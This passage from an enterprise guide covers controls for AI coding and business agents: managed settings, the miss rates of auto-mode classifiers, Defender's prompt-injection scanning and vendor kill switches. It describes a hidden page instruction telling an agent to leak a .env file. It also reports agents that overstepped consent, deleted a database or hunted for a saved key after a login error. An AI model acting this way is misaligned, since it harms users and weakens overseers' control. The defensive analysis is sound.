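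Rules sent through device management or as a file also reach most running sessions without a restart, but only after the company's own tools deliver them to each laptop. In an emergency, it is better to end the process on the affected computer, which the developer can do at once, and to revoke the credentials the agent could use. The company can then send out a rule prohibiting the action to keep the agent from repeating it after a restart.

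### OpenAI's Codex

Claude Code's managed settings don't apply to any other program, so a company that also uses Codex has to write a second set of rules. According to OpenAI, Codex's sandbox mode determines what the agent can technically do, such as where it can write and whether it can use the network. A separate approval policy determines when the agent needs the user's permission, for example to leave the sandbox.

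Administrators limit both in a file called `requirements.toml`. A file equivalent to the Claude Code example might begin:

```toml
allowed_approval_policies = ["untrusted", "on-request"]
allowed_sandbox_modes = ["read-only", "workspace-write"]

[permissions.filesystem]
deny_read = ["/**/*.env"]
```

The first line leaves out the "never" policy, under which Codex wouldn't ask for approval. The second lets Codex read files or write in the project's workspace, but leaves out full-access mode. If a developer chooses a forbidden value, Codex switches to a permitted one and notifies the developer, according to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*.

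The last line prevents Codex from reading files whose names end in `.env`. On a Mac or Linux computer, the sandbox applies this rule to both Codex's own file tools and the commands Codex runs, so the test program from the earlier example couldn't read the passwords. On Windows, the rule covers only Codex's own file tools, so a company that uses the same file on all its laptops gets less protection on the Windows ones.

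Requirements can also forbid particular commands or make Codex ask before running them. They can't allow a command, and if several rules match, the strictest applies. An administrator can attach a reason to a rule. OpenAI's example forbids a deletion command and recommends a safer alternative, which should help the agent continue.

OpenAI distinguishes requirements from managed defaults, which are only starting values. Developers can change a default during a session, and Codex restores it at the next launch. An administrator who puts a restriction in the defaults file by mistake will see it work at first and may not realize that developers can turn it off.

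Codex accepts requirements from OpenAI's cloud service, device management on a Mac and a system file. If several sources set the same field, Codex uses the cloud's value, but the other sources can fill fields that the cloud leaves empty. Adding an unrelated setting in the cloud therefore doesn't disable a password rule on the device, whereas it can in Claude Code's default arrangement.

Administrators can assign different cloud requirements to different groups of Codex users. Suppose contractors may only read files, and members of the payments team must use the "on-request" approval policy. For a contractor on the payments team, Codex applies only the requirements of the first matching group. If that is the contractors' group, the approval requirement doesn't apply. The company could put rules that everyone needs in the device's system file, which Codex uses for anything the cloud requirements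 leave unset.

OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace*, a help page from September, similarly recommends a baseline for general restrictions and a targeted policy for a selected group. Both control whether Codex may operate websites and desktop applications, which can matter as much as its access to files.

Cloud delivery of Codex's requirements has the same weakness as Claude Code's default. If Codex has no valid saved copy of the cloud rules and the service doesn't respond, it continues without them. OpenAI says changes apply to the users they cover as soon as they are saved, but a new session may first use an unexpired copy of the old rules. Changes sent through device management take effect at the next launch. A company that intends to use requirements in an emergency should therefore test how long a harmless change takes to reach a running session.

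In July, OpenAI was also testing permission profiles, named sets of rules for files and network access. Administrators can list the profiles that developers may choose, and Codex refuses all others, including any that OpenAI adds later. Within a profile, a specific rule can override a broader one. OpenAI's *Permissions* gives the example of blocking a user's documents folder but allowing one folder inside it. In Claude Code, an allow rule can never make an exception to a deny rule, so an administrator who writes rules for both products has to remember the difference.

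OpenAI (2026) described in May how it runs Codex internally. It requires the sandbox, allows network connections to expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. It also varies its settings by team and user group. The logs record the developer's request, the approvals and the results of tool calls. When security software on a laptop reports something suspicious, staff can compare the alert with the developer's request, which would help them distinguish an attack from an agent that went further than the developer asked.

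### Why approval prompts wear off

Asking the developer about anything the rules don't settle is less safe if the developer approves requests by reflex. Anthropic is concerned about this habit, known as approval fatigue, and AWS also warns about it. Anthropic reported in March that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. Most prompts probably concerned harmless commands, so a high rate doesn't prove that people were careless.

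An experiment that Anthropic published in August gives better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

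The testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have cared less about damaging it than employees would. Still, the decline within a session is hard to explain except by habit or fatigue. Claude Code's users also reject more when they have something more substantial to judge. They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

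Many developers had already found the prompts burdensome. By June 2026, about half of the developers who used Claude Code from the command line had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command.

### Auto mode

In auto mode, a second model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, reviews the agent's actions in place of the developer. Anthropic first released the mode as a research preview on the Team plan, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The deny and ask rules set by the developer's company still apply first. In the March version, Claude Code then allowed file reads and edits inside the project without further review, because developers can inspect and reverse those edits. It sent most other actions, including shell commands, to the classifier.

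The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and errs toward blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the action more carefully and may allow it. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files the agent has read. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier, and hostile text in a file can't reach it directly.

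Anthropic tested this arrangement in March on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes auto mode much less annoying but also less strict. It reduces wrongly blocked calls from about 850 to 40 in 10,000, and more than doubles the share of overeager actions that get through, to 17%. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", but it comes from only 52 examples, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

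In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. A developer who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change may not have agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A second model can therefore make the same mistake as the invoice agent that renews a contract.

Christodorescu and colleagues' warning about repeated attempts also applies to the classifier, because it is a model. Auto mode limits such attempts by returning to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, but this does not stop a dangerous action that the classifier allows on the first attempt. In March, sessions with no user present ended at the limit instead of returning to manual approval.

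In the August experiment, auto mode stopped more dangerous commands than ordinary prompts did. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. In 800 cases it blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in only six cases the tester refused a command that auto mode allowed. The test commands were clearly dangerous, though, so they were easier to judge than actions whose danger depends on what the user meant.

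Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because developers choose their own mode and may choose auto mode for safer work. Another limitation is that a model graded the sessions.

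Another test compared Claude Code with Codex, which has a similar feature called Auto-review. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned, tried to divert each agent with hostile instructions hidden in material it read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Auto mode can't explain much of that gap, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even without it. OpenAI also updated Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

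Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans from 14 August but left it optional for Enterprise customers. In October it promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing their default. Administrators can choose a default mode for everyone or turn auto mode off. Garner Health used managed settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees.

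Auto mode is a large improvement for developers who would otherwise skip every check. Anthropic concedes that it may be a step backwards for someone who reads each command carefully, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems. A company can combine auto mode with human review, because a managed ask rule produces a prompt even in auto mode. If it writes such rules only for the few commands that could cause serious damage, developers will see fewer prompts and will probably read them more carefully.

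## Intune and Defender: controlling agents through the company's device management

The managed settings in Claude Code and Codex don't apply to another vendor's agent that an employee downloaded without asking. A company can control such agents through the software that manages the computer. Microsoft Intune lets administrators set rules for a company's laptops and phones, and Microsoft Defender protects those devices against attacks. Both now cover local agents, including many from Microsoft's competitors.

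A company can use Intune and Defender to find agents, cut off computers that have an unapproved agent, confine approved agents to certain folders and networks, and interrupt an action that looks like an attack. The details below come from Microsoft's *A guide to governing local AI agents with Intune*, published on 17 November 2026, and Microsoft's product documentation and announcements from June to November.

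### Finding agents on company computers

Defender identifies agents by their activity, so it can find a command-line tool that isn't in the list of installed programs. The feature became generally available for Windows and macOS on 29 October, according to Microsoft's *Now generally available*. It requires Defender for Endpoint P2 or a higher plan, and it finds only agents on Microsoft's list, so it would probably miss an agent that an employee wrote at home.

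Defender shows each agent's version, vendor, computer and user account. It also lists the MCP servers the agent is set up to use, which helps security staff decide which agents to look at first. For example, a coding agent connected to the customer database deserves more attention than one that can only edit files.

Defender counts each combination of user, device and agent type as one agent. If a developer runs Claude Code in 15 project folders on one laptop, Defender counts one agent. The total therefore shows how widely employees have installed agents but gives little indication of how much they use them.

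Intune keeps a separate inventory of programs that came from the Microsoft Store or registered with Windows as ordinary applications. It finds fewer agents than Defender, but a company needs it to block agents because it supplies the identifier that the blocking rule uses. The inventory is off by default. KBY Technologies' *Intune Software Compliance Policy for AI Agents*, a news report from 5 December, explains that administrators must assign a collection policy and select the optional property that contains the identifier.

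### Twenty, forty or sixty agents

Published counts of the agents that Microsoft's products can find range from about 20 to 60:

- Defender's count was "more than 20" when Microsoft introduced discovery at its Build conference earlier in the year.
- By 29 October it was "more than 50", but that figure includes MCP servers as well as agents.
- On 17 November Microsoft put the number of agent types on Windows at 60, growing to 65, according to ThreatRoundup's *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (2026), which summarizes a Dark Reading article.
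- A week later, Nair (2026), in *Manage And Monitor 40 Local AI Agents In Microsoft 365 Admin Centre*, gave a count of 40.

The counts differ mainly because they describe different products at different times. Sixty is the best available figure for what Microsoft's combined tools could detect on Windows in mid-November. Forty is the count for one page in the Microsoft 365 admin centre, a preview feature that companies must opt into.

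The admin centre can block only some of the agents it can detect. Nair's table names 23 agents that it can detect, of which it can block seven: Google's Gemini CLI and six extensions for the VS Code editor. The 16 that it can detect but not block include the command-line versions of Claude Code and Codex, and the code editor Cursor. Before relying on any of these controls, a company should check whether the agents its employees use are on the list for that control.

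### An unapproved agent on a sales laptop

Intune's software compliance policy, in public preview, marks a computer as noncompliant if it has an unapproved agent, and Conditional Access then blocks that computer from company data. Companies already use the same process to enforce disk encryption and up-to-date versions of Windows (Burgerhout, 2026, *Microsoft Ignite 2026*), so the only new element is the list of forbidden programs.

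The walkthrough by Nair (2026), in *Software Compliance Policy In Intune Helps Detect And Block Unauthorized AI Agents*, uses ChatGPT Desktop as the forbidden program. Suppose a company has set up the same policy, and an employee in sales installs ChatGPT Desktop on a work laptop at 9:00. Events might run as follows:

1. At 9:10 the employee asks the agent to analyse a customer list saved on the laptop. Nothing prevents this, because Intune doesn't yet know about the program.
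2. At 13:00 Intune collects the laptop's inventory, which it does several times a day. It finds the forbidden identifier, marks the laptop as noncompliant and emails the employee instructions to uninstall the program.
3. Entra refuses the laptop new access tokens for any service that requires a compliant device. Email, shared files and Teams stop working as the existing tokens expire.
4. The employee opens Company Portal, Intune's app for employees, which names the program to remove. The employee uninstalls it and requests a new check.
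5. Intune confirms that the laptop is compliant again, and Entra resumes issuing tokens.

The policy locks out the laptop but doesn't stop the agent. Between steps 2 and 4, ChatGPT Desktop can still open the customer list, send it over the internet and use any service that doesn't rely on Entra for sign-in. To stop the agent immediately, someone has to end its process or disconnect the laptop from the network.

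The lockout may not keep the agent away from all the data protected by Conditional Access. Nair (2026), in *MXC Containment Policies To Control AI Agent Permissions And Access*, warns that an employee with a noncompliant device might get around the restriction by asking an AI agent to fetch information from their inbox. This could happen if, for example, the agent reads the mailbox from its vendor's servers, because the request wouldn't come from the employee's device. A company worried about this should also review which outside applications have permission to read employees' mail.

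Conditional Access blocks the whole device, even if the agent has never run, so an employee who installed an AI app out of curiosity could lose email in the middle of a working day. KBY Technologies recommends first checking the inventory to see what people have installed, then testing the policy on a small group with a harmless app. Administrators can also write a custom message explaining the lockout, which should reduce calls to the help desk.

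### Agents that the compliance policy misses

The compliance policy relies on a program's identifier in Windows, which many coding agents lack. Administrators can't select editor extensions, standalone program files or packages from npm, a service developers use to install software from the command line. The policy therefore suits desktop apps much better than the command-line agents that developers tend to prefer.

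The admin centre partly fills this gap because it can block six VS Code extensions. But neither control would block a copy of Claude Code that a developer installed through npm. Defender would report it, and an administrator would then have to ask the developer to remove it. An agent with more than one desktop app can also need several entries in the policy.

Microsoft's *Local AI Agent Baseline* is a cruder option for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and others like it. It is a set of Intune settings that interfere with the software such agents run on. Its firewall rules, for example, restrict outgoing connections from Node.js, a common environment for running JavaScript programs. Microsoft warns that the settings may not block every way of running an agent and may affect other software. They could suit an accounting department, where few people need Node.js, but a company would probably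 have to exempt its web developers.

### Confining an approved agent

A company may want to keep even an approved agent out of certain folders. Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) let an agent's developer run each task inside a boundary that Windows enforces. An administrator can use an agent containment policy in Intune to limit what an agent may request for its container. The policy can deny access to a folder, make the folder read-only or allow changes to it, and can control network access.

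For example, an administrator might let Codex change files in a project folder but block its access to the folder that holds passwords. If Codex requests a container with access to both, Windows rejects the request and returns enough information for Codex to adjust it. Codex can then request access to the project folder alone, and Windows creates the container.

The container could close the gap in Codex's own file rules on Windows, which don't cover the commands it runs. The container's limits also apply to code that the agent generates and runs. An administrator can test whether the gap is closed by asking Codex to open a forbidden file, first with its file tool and then with a command.

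The ceiling applies only to agents whose developers have adopted MXC. Intune initially covers Codex CLI and GitHub Copilot CLI. An unapproved agent that never requests a container runs with all the employee's permissions, so containment helps with agents the company already trusts to some extent.

Companies may also have to wait for the Intune policies. Microsoft wrote on 17 November that it was "rolling out" the policies, but on 20 November Nair described them as a private preview, open only to selected customers. Microsoft calls MXC itself generally available on Windows 11, so a company could have laptops that support the containers but no way yet to set the ceiling.

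MXC may eventually help investigators distinguish a local agent's actions from the employee's. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (June 2026) describes a form of MXC in which the agent works in a separate Windows session under its own account. Windows records the agent's activity under that account. Microsoft planned to start with sessions that need no user interaction, which would suit an overnight code review better than a coding assistant that a developer talks to all day.

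### Interrupting an action

Defender's runtime protection checks an agent while it works, mainly for prompt injection. According to Microsoft, Defender scans for hidden instructions when the user submits a prompt, before the agent uses a tool, and after the tool returns a result.

In Microsoft's example, a coding agent opens a project's documentation page to answer a question. The page contains a hidden instruction to read the local `.env` file and post its contents, including any passwords, to an outside address. Defender scans the page when the tool returns it, detects the instruction and blocks the action before any data leaves the computer. The developer sees a message in the agent's window and a Windows notification, and the security team receives an alert.

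That is how block mode works, but in audit mode Defender would raise an alert and let the agent continue, so the passwords could still leak. Microsoft recommends starting in audit mode on a few computers, reviewing the alerts for one to two weeks, and then extending audit mode to more computers before turning on blocking. Reviewing the alerts shows a company how often Defender flags harmless work, but not which attacks it misses. To look for missed attacks, the company could plant harmless hidden instructions in a test project and check whether Defender raises an alert.

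Defender scans the results that tools return, which the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode does not do. But Defender is less likely to help when there is no attack. If an agent misreads its instructions and deletes a colleague's work, there is no hidden instruction for Defender to find. Auto mode's classifier does try to judge whether the user wanted the action.

Defender also doesn't monitor the agent's process continuously. If an agent starts a long script, these scans cover the command and its output but not each step the script takes.

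At the end of October, runtime protection was still in preview and only for Windows. Microsoft began with Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, which have hooks, or points where outside software can inspect an action and stop it. For some agents without hooks, Defender inspects network traffic instead. According to jeffreyappel.nl's *Configure AI agent runtime protection preview with Microsoft Defender for Endpoint*, Intune's ready-made profile turns on only hook-based inspection, and administrators have to deploy a script to turn on network inspection. A company that uses only the profile could easily assume it has protected agents that Defender isn't inspecting.

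| Control | Operating systems | Agents covered | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery in Defender | Windows, macOS | More than 50 agents and MCP servers | Generally available |
| Software compliance policy | Windows | Desktop apps with a Windows identifier | Public preview |
| Containment policy for MXC | Windows 11 | Codex CLI and GitHub Copilot CLI first | Private preview, rolling out |
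| Runtime protection | Windows | Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI first, then others | Preview |

A company can use these tools to find agents on a Mac, but it can't use the other three controls there. Burgerhout advises treating private previews as a sign of where Microsoft is heading and leaving them out of rollout plans. A company that follows this advice when choosing controls in December 2026 would not rely on containment policies.

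### Personal laptops and phones

A personal laptop that the company doesn't manage appears in neither Defender's inventory nor Intune's. But if Conditional Access requires a compliant device, Entra blocks the laptop because Intune has never confirmed that it meets the company's rules. An agent on the laptop then can't use the employee's sign-in to fetch protected data, even if no one knows the agent is there.

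Intune may miss forbidden agents on personal laptops that the company only partly manages. Its inventory covers computers that are enrolled in Intune and joined to the company's Entra directory. Many personal computers are only registered with Entra, which is a looser connection, and KBY Technologies warns that these may never appear in the inventory. If such a laptop passes the company's other compliance checks, it might keep its access to company data with a forbidden agent installed. A company that allows these laptops should install a forbidden test app on one and check whether the laptop loses access.

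Intune's app protection policies control work data inside individual apps on iPhones, iPads and Android devices, and the employee doesn't have to enrol the device. Microsoft Copilot, GitHub Copilot, Claude and ChatGPT support these policies. An administrator can require a PIN to open the app, restrict copying and pasting, and prevent employees from saving work files to personal storage. These rules apply on the device and don't limit what an agent does with the data on its vendor's servers.

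### Monitoring employees' prompts

Employees may reasonably object to some of this monitoring. Runtime protection scans what they type to an agent, and people ask AI assistants about things they wouldn't put in a work email, such as how to complain about a manager or request time off for an illness. When Defender raises an alert, the security team gets information about the session, so a colleague may learn what the employee was working on. Audit mode is no more private than block mode, because Defender scans the same text in both.

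Discovery is less intrusive because it shows which agents someone uses and what those agents connect to, but not the conversations. Intune's application inventory includes programs that have nothing to do with AI. Companies that add Microsoft's network service, Global Secure Access, can also see details of an agent's network requests and of the data it sends and receives.

A company has the strongest case for monitoring when a coding agent runs on a company laptop and can access production systems. A hidden instruction could cause the agent to expose customers' data, and the scans check for attacks, not how hard someone works. The case is much weaker for a personal phone, where an app protection policy can protect work data without the company managing the whole device.

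A company can limit the intrusion on employees' privacy by turning on runtime protection only for groups whose agents can reach sensitive systems. It should tell those employees beforehand that Defender scans their prompts, and decide who may open the alerts. Windows Security also shows employees each detection on their own computer, the agent involved, and what Defender did.

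## ServiceNow, CrowdStrike and Okta: stopping agents across a whole company

Intune and Defender act on the computers that a company manages. Many agents run elsewhere, on cloud servers or inside another vendor's product, and a security team in a hurry may not know where. ServiceNow, CrowdStrike and Okta each sell what they call a kill switch, meant to stop agents across a whole company in an emergency. Each switch cuts off different things, so an agent that one would stop may keep running when a company uses another.

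The details below come from the vendors' product pages as they stood in autumn 2026 and from press reports between September and early December.

### What each product cuts off

ServiceNow sells software that large companies use to run internal services, such as IT support, and to keep an inventory of their equipment and programs. Its AI Control Tower manages AI systems in a similar way. An administrator writes a policy once, and the software sends it to every connected enforcement point. Each enforcement point makes most decisions locally and contacts the central server only when a rule depends on shared information.

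The kill switch is one of these policies. According to ServiceNow, it can block a single session, a device, an agent, a model or everything at once. Administrators can also see which systems a policy affects, which is worth checking before they block a model that many agents share. Because the kill switch works like any other policy, it leaves the same audit record and probably has the same weaknesses. It can't stop an agent that no enforcement point covers, and an enforcement point that has lost its connection may keep applying the policies it last received.

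ServiceNow doesn't specify which employees may use the kill switch. A company should decide this itself, since anyone who can block everything can also do so by mistake. An administrator can also pick a type of threat and a threshold, and the software automatically contains any agent that crosses it. ServiceNow labels the whole feature an "MVP release". MVP stands for minimum viable product, usually a first version with only the essentials.

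CrowdStrike, best known for software that protects computers against attacks, launched its AI Kill Switch on 3 November. CrowdStrike's product page, *AI Detection and Response*, describes a control that cuts off access to chosen models and providers at a gateway. This gateway sits between agents and their models, unlike AgentCore's, which sits between agents and their tools. It can be CrowdStrike's own or another vendor's, according to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026).

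According to CrowdStrike's press release, as quoted in Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026), an authorized administrator can end an agent where it runs, stop it from launching again and cut its network access. EconoTimes reported on launch day that only the model cutoff was live and that CrowdStrike had given no release date for the feature that ends agents on devices, though some press coverage treated all of these controls as available. The product page also lists a cutoff by type of agent as "coming soon".

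CrowdStrike has other ways to act on a computer. The sensor it installs on each device can act on an agent's local processes, files and commands, according to a CrowdStrike post of 13 November reproduced in Releasebot's *CrowdStrike Release Notes* (2026). Analysts in its round-the-clock monitoring service can also isolate an affected computer. To get an agent off a laptop today, a customer would have to use one of these as well as the kill switch.

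Like Entra, Okta manages sign-ins and accounts. An administrator uses its kill switch by deactivating the agent in Okta's Admin Console, which withdraws the agent's access to every system it reaches through Okta. Okta encourages customers to do this on suspicion alone and investigate afterwards. The kill switch is generally available, and an automatic version, which would deactivate an agent when its risk score rises, is "coming soon".

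The switch works only on agents that connect through Okta, and Okta thinks most agents in production don't go through a governed identity system. It describes coding assistants that get into company systems with API keys saved in settings files. Okta can route such an assistant's tool calls through a proxy on the customer's servers, but it sells this as a consulting project.

| | ServiceNow AI Control Tower | CrowdStrike AI Kill Switch | Okta for AI Agents |
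|---|---|---|---|
| What it cuts off | Whatever the policy names, from one session to everything | Access to chosen models or providers | Access to systems connected through Okta |
| Who may trigger it | Not specified | An authorized administrator | An Okta administrator |
| Automatic trigger | Yes, at a threshold the company sets | None described | Planned |
| What may carry on | Agents and routes without an enforcement point | Scripts already running; agents that bypass the gateway | The agent's process; access through other credentials |
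| How access returns | An administrator withdraws the policy | An administrator restores access to the model | An administrator reactivates the agent |
| Release label | "MVP release" | Available since 3 November | Generally available |

The vendors describe stopping agents in much more detail than restarting them, so the row on how access returns is inferred from how each switch works.

### A payments agent halfway through a batch

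Suppose an agent starts paying 200 suppliers at 14:00 on a Friday. It makes four payments a minute, so it should finish at 14:50. At 14:20, after 80 payments, a clerk notices that several went to a bank account nobody in finance recognizes. Someone has planted false account details in the supplier records that the agent reads.

The company has all three products. The agent runs on a company server, reaches its model through CrowdStrike's gateway and signs in to the payment system with a token from Okta. A ServiceNow enforcement point sits between the server and the payment system. What happens next depends on which switch the administrator uses.

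The effect of CrowdStrike's switch depends on how the agent makes the payments. If the model issues a separate tool call for each one, the agent stalls within seconds, although a payment that the model has already requested may still go out. If the model instead wrote a script at 14:00 to work through the whole list, the script no longer needs the model, and CrowdStrike's gateway can't stop local processes. All 120 remaining payments could then go out by 14:50 while the administrator's screen shows the model as blocked.

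Cutting off the model also stops every other agent that reaches it through the gateway, such as one that answers customers. According to Releasebot's copy of the November post, a company can set usage limits for each application. An administrator might be able to stop only the payments agent by reducing its limit to almost nothing, but should test this before an emergency.

When an administrator restores access to the model, the agent could also immediately resume the batch with the false account details still in place, because some harnesses keep retrying failed requests. Ending the agent's process during the halt prevents this.

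Okta's switch can also stop the script if the script uses its Okta token. But as with Entra, a one-hour token issued to the agent at 14:00 might keep working until 15:00, and the script needs it only until 14:50. Okta promises to cut off access across connected systems in a single action, and a company can test whether its own payment system drops a deactivated agent immediately.

Deactivating the agent does not disable a payment key saved in a settings file. An agent that loses its usual access may search for such a key, as one of Anthropic's agents did after a login error. The payments agent may also have passed work to a second agent that emails suppliers to say their money is on the way. The second agent has its own account, so it could keep sending emails. An early-access Okta feature records who authorized each handoff between agents, which would at least help the administrator find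 the second agent.

ServiceNow's switch suits this case best, because the enforcement point can reject the next payment whether it comes from the model or from a script. The administrator still has to choose whether to block the session, the agent or the server. If the policy covers only the current session, a colleague who sees the batch fail may start it again in a new session and pay the same false accounts. Blocking the agent prevents that. Blocking the server would also stop any other agents on it, which makes sense only if the administrator suspects that an attacker controls the server.

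None of the three products can get the first 80 payments back. Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, calls a kill switch "an emergency brake, not a rewind button" in remarks that Slashdot quotes. Kaushik adds that its value depends on how quickly someone notices the problem, and here four more payments go out each minute. The finance department has to phone the bank, ask it to hold any payments it hasn't processed and try to recall the rest, and it shouldn't wait for the security team to finish first.

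Restarting takes more care than stopping. The company should check the bank's records to see which payments went through, because the agent's list may be wrong. For instance, the bank may have accepted payment 81 just as the halt cut off the confirmation. If someone runs the batch again from the top, the agent will pay at least 80 suppliers twice. A unique reference on each payment guards against this if the payment system rejects any reference that has already been used. Staff also have to correct the false account details before they lift the halt. Then they can give the agent a new list of only the unpaid suppliers.

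### Full stop or gradual restriction

Stopping the batch also does some harm, because up to 120 suppliers don't get their money before the weekend, and most of them have nothing to do with the fraud.

Olivier (2026), in *It's a dimmer switch, not a kill switch*, makes the fullest case for restricting agents gradually. The article appears on the site of Cerbos, which sells software that decides what users and agents may do. Olivier credits the dimmer comparison to Jonathan Chan, a former security executive at Episource. Olivier is mainly concerned with agents whose work a business can't easily interrupt. Patients wait if a hospital shuts down the agent that handles referrals, and if an insurer shuts down the agent that assesses claims, a backlog builds up against a deadline that regulators may enforce. Someone then has to finish the agent's work by hand, possibly in the middle of the night.

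Olivier would instead take access away in steps. The company might first remove the agent from its most sensitive systems, then let it read but not change records, or require a person's approval for payments above a certain amount. The company then restores access if the agent turns out to be fine, or keeps removing it until the agent has none. At 14:20, the payments company could have required approval for payments to any supplier whose bank details had changed in the past month. Most of the remaining payments might then have gone out on time.

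But the best argument for a full stop is that at 14:20 nobody knew the supplier records were the problem, and the administrator needs a diagnosis to narrow the right permission. If the attacker had also stolen the agent's credentials, a rule about changed bank details would have left the attacker free to do everything else the agent could do. Okta similarly tells customers to deactivate first and investigate later. Speed matters too, and Livingston (2026) warns in *The AI agent kill switch problem* that identity controls can't keep up with attacks at machine speed. A single switch is also easier to rehearse, and a night-shift employee who has never heard of the agent can use it.

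On speed, Olivier answers that policy changes reach every agent within seconds and that companies can still turn agents off as a last step. This is a good answer for a company that has routed every agent action through a policy check and planned the steps in advance. A company that hasn't decided what a restricted payments agent may do is unlikely to decide well during an attack. Some of the intermediate steps are also less safe than they sound. For example, an agent with read-only access to patient records can still leak them if it can send messages.

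One of Olivier's examples, a coding agent that deleted a production database, gives little support to either side, because a deletion can finish before anyone uses a switch or a dimmer. Permissions that excluded deletions from the start would have helped more.

ServiceNow's position is somewhere between the two. Anthony (2026), in *ServiceNow says AI agent kill switches need business context*, reports a September interview with Bhakti Pitre, a ServiceNow vice president, at Okta's conference. Pitre would pause and investigate an agent that has merely stopped producing results, but would shut down an agent that has permission to offer 10% discounts and starts giving 100% after a prompt injection. Pitre also wants companies to know which business processes depend on an agent before they stop it.

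These arguments follow the vendors' products fairly closely. CrowdStrike and Okta sell a switch, Cerbos sells adjustable rules, and ServiceNow sells the map of business processes that Pitre recommends. Okta also sells rules that depend on the circumstances of each action, and its example is a procurement agent that can approve invoices up to $10,000. This doesn't make the arguments wrong, but they rest on examples, and figures on how much damage companies suffer from halting agents too readily or too late would be useful.

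For many agents, a company can decide whether to interrupt one by comparing the harm from another hour of faulty work with the harm from an hour's interruption. A wrong payment is hard to recover and most suppliers can wait an hour, so a faulty payments agent should immediately lose its power to pay, though it could keep preparing invoices if nobody suspects stolen credentials. For an agent handling urgent hospital referrals, an interruption may well do more harm than the fault, unless staff can take over by hand. It makes sense to decide this for each agent before it goes into use and to record the decision where the night shift will find it.

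### How many companies can stop an agent in one step

Whichever approach they prefer, most companies may not have a single switch to use. *AI agent governance has an off switch problem* (Zorz, 2026) reports a November survey of 214 leaders in which two out of three couldn't cut off an agent in a single move. The survey platform Gather ran the survey, which the article attributes to NewCore. NewCore's chief executive argues in the article that the off switch belongs with the identity provider, the service that issues an agent's credentials.

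With a random sample of that size, the true share could be from about 60% to 73%, and respondents on a survey platform may not be typical of companies. The question's wording matters more, and Zorz only paraphrases it, as whether leaders could pull the plug on a misbehaving agent. On that definition, a company that needs two steps and thirty seconds would count as unable, while a company with one button would count as able even if the agent's token kept working for another hour.

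The leaders also described their own companies without testing their answers. Most said they were confident they could list every agent at their company, yet six in ten of those leaders had found an unapproved or unknown agent in the past year. A company can't switch off an agent it doesn't know about, so the share of companies that could stop any agent in one move is probably well below a third.

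Much of the problem seems to come from agents logging in under employees' accounts. Most of the companies allow this, and most use at least three sign-in methods side by side. To stop such an agent, an administrator may have to track down several logins or lock out the employee. Companies that gave every agent a named owner were almost three times as likely to have a one-move switch. The survey can't show that naming owners caused this, since well-organized companies may simply do both.

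The results for gradual restriction are also discouraging, as only a third of the companies limit an agent's permissions to its current task. When Gather asked leaders what agents could do without a person's approval and, a few minutes later, what should require approval, half named at least one of the same actions in both answers. Companies without these finer controls would have to build them before they could use them in an emergency.

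Okta cites a 2026 survey of senior technology leaders in which 90% of organizations had no way to govern what their agents do in production, but gives neither the survey's name nor its sample size. If 90% had no control at all, a third of companies could hardly have a one-move switch, so the two surveys must have measured different things or reached very different companies. Okta also reports that 54% had a security incident related to an agent acting unexpectedly, while Livingston reports that an agent had led to an incident at 41% of organizations.

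### Legal duties to be able to stop a system

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to disregard or reverse a system's output, and to intervene in its operation or stop it in a safe state. The oversight must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which a company uses it.

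An agent that pays suppliers' invoices would not normally count as high-risk under the EU AI Act, but one that decides on consumer loans probably would. Article 14 doesn't settle the dispute over full stops for such an agent. The word "intervene" leaves room for gradual restriction, and a halt that leaves loans half processed may not be a safe state. A provider would be wise to offer both gradual restriction and a full stop. A model cutoff like CrowdStrike's would be weak evidence of compliance on its own, because a script could keep approving loans after the model stopped.

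Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that came into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, including hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The National Law Review gave the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

*Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) describes several bills that members of the US Congress have proposed on the subject. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in late July, would require developers to throttle, suspend or shut down systems that could cause catastrophic damage. The Stop Rogue AI Act, from September, would direct NIST to develop standards for controlling agents. The AI Emergency Button Act followed later that month.

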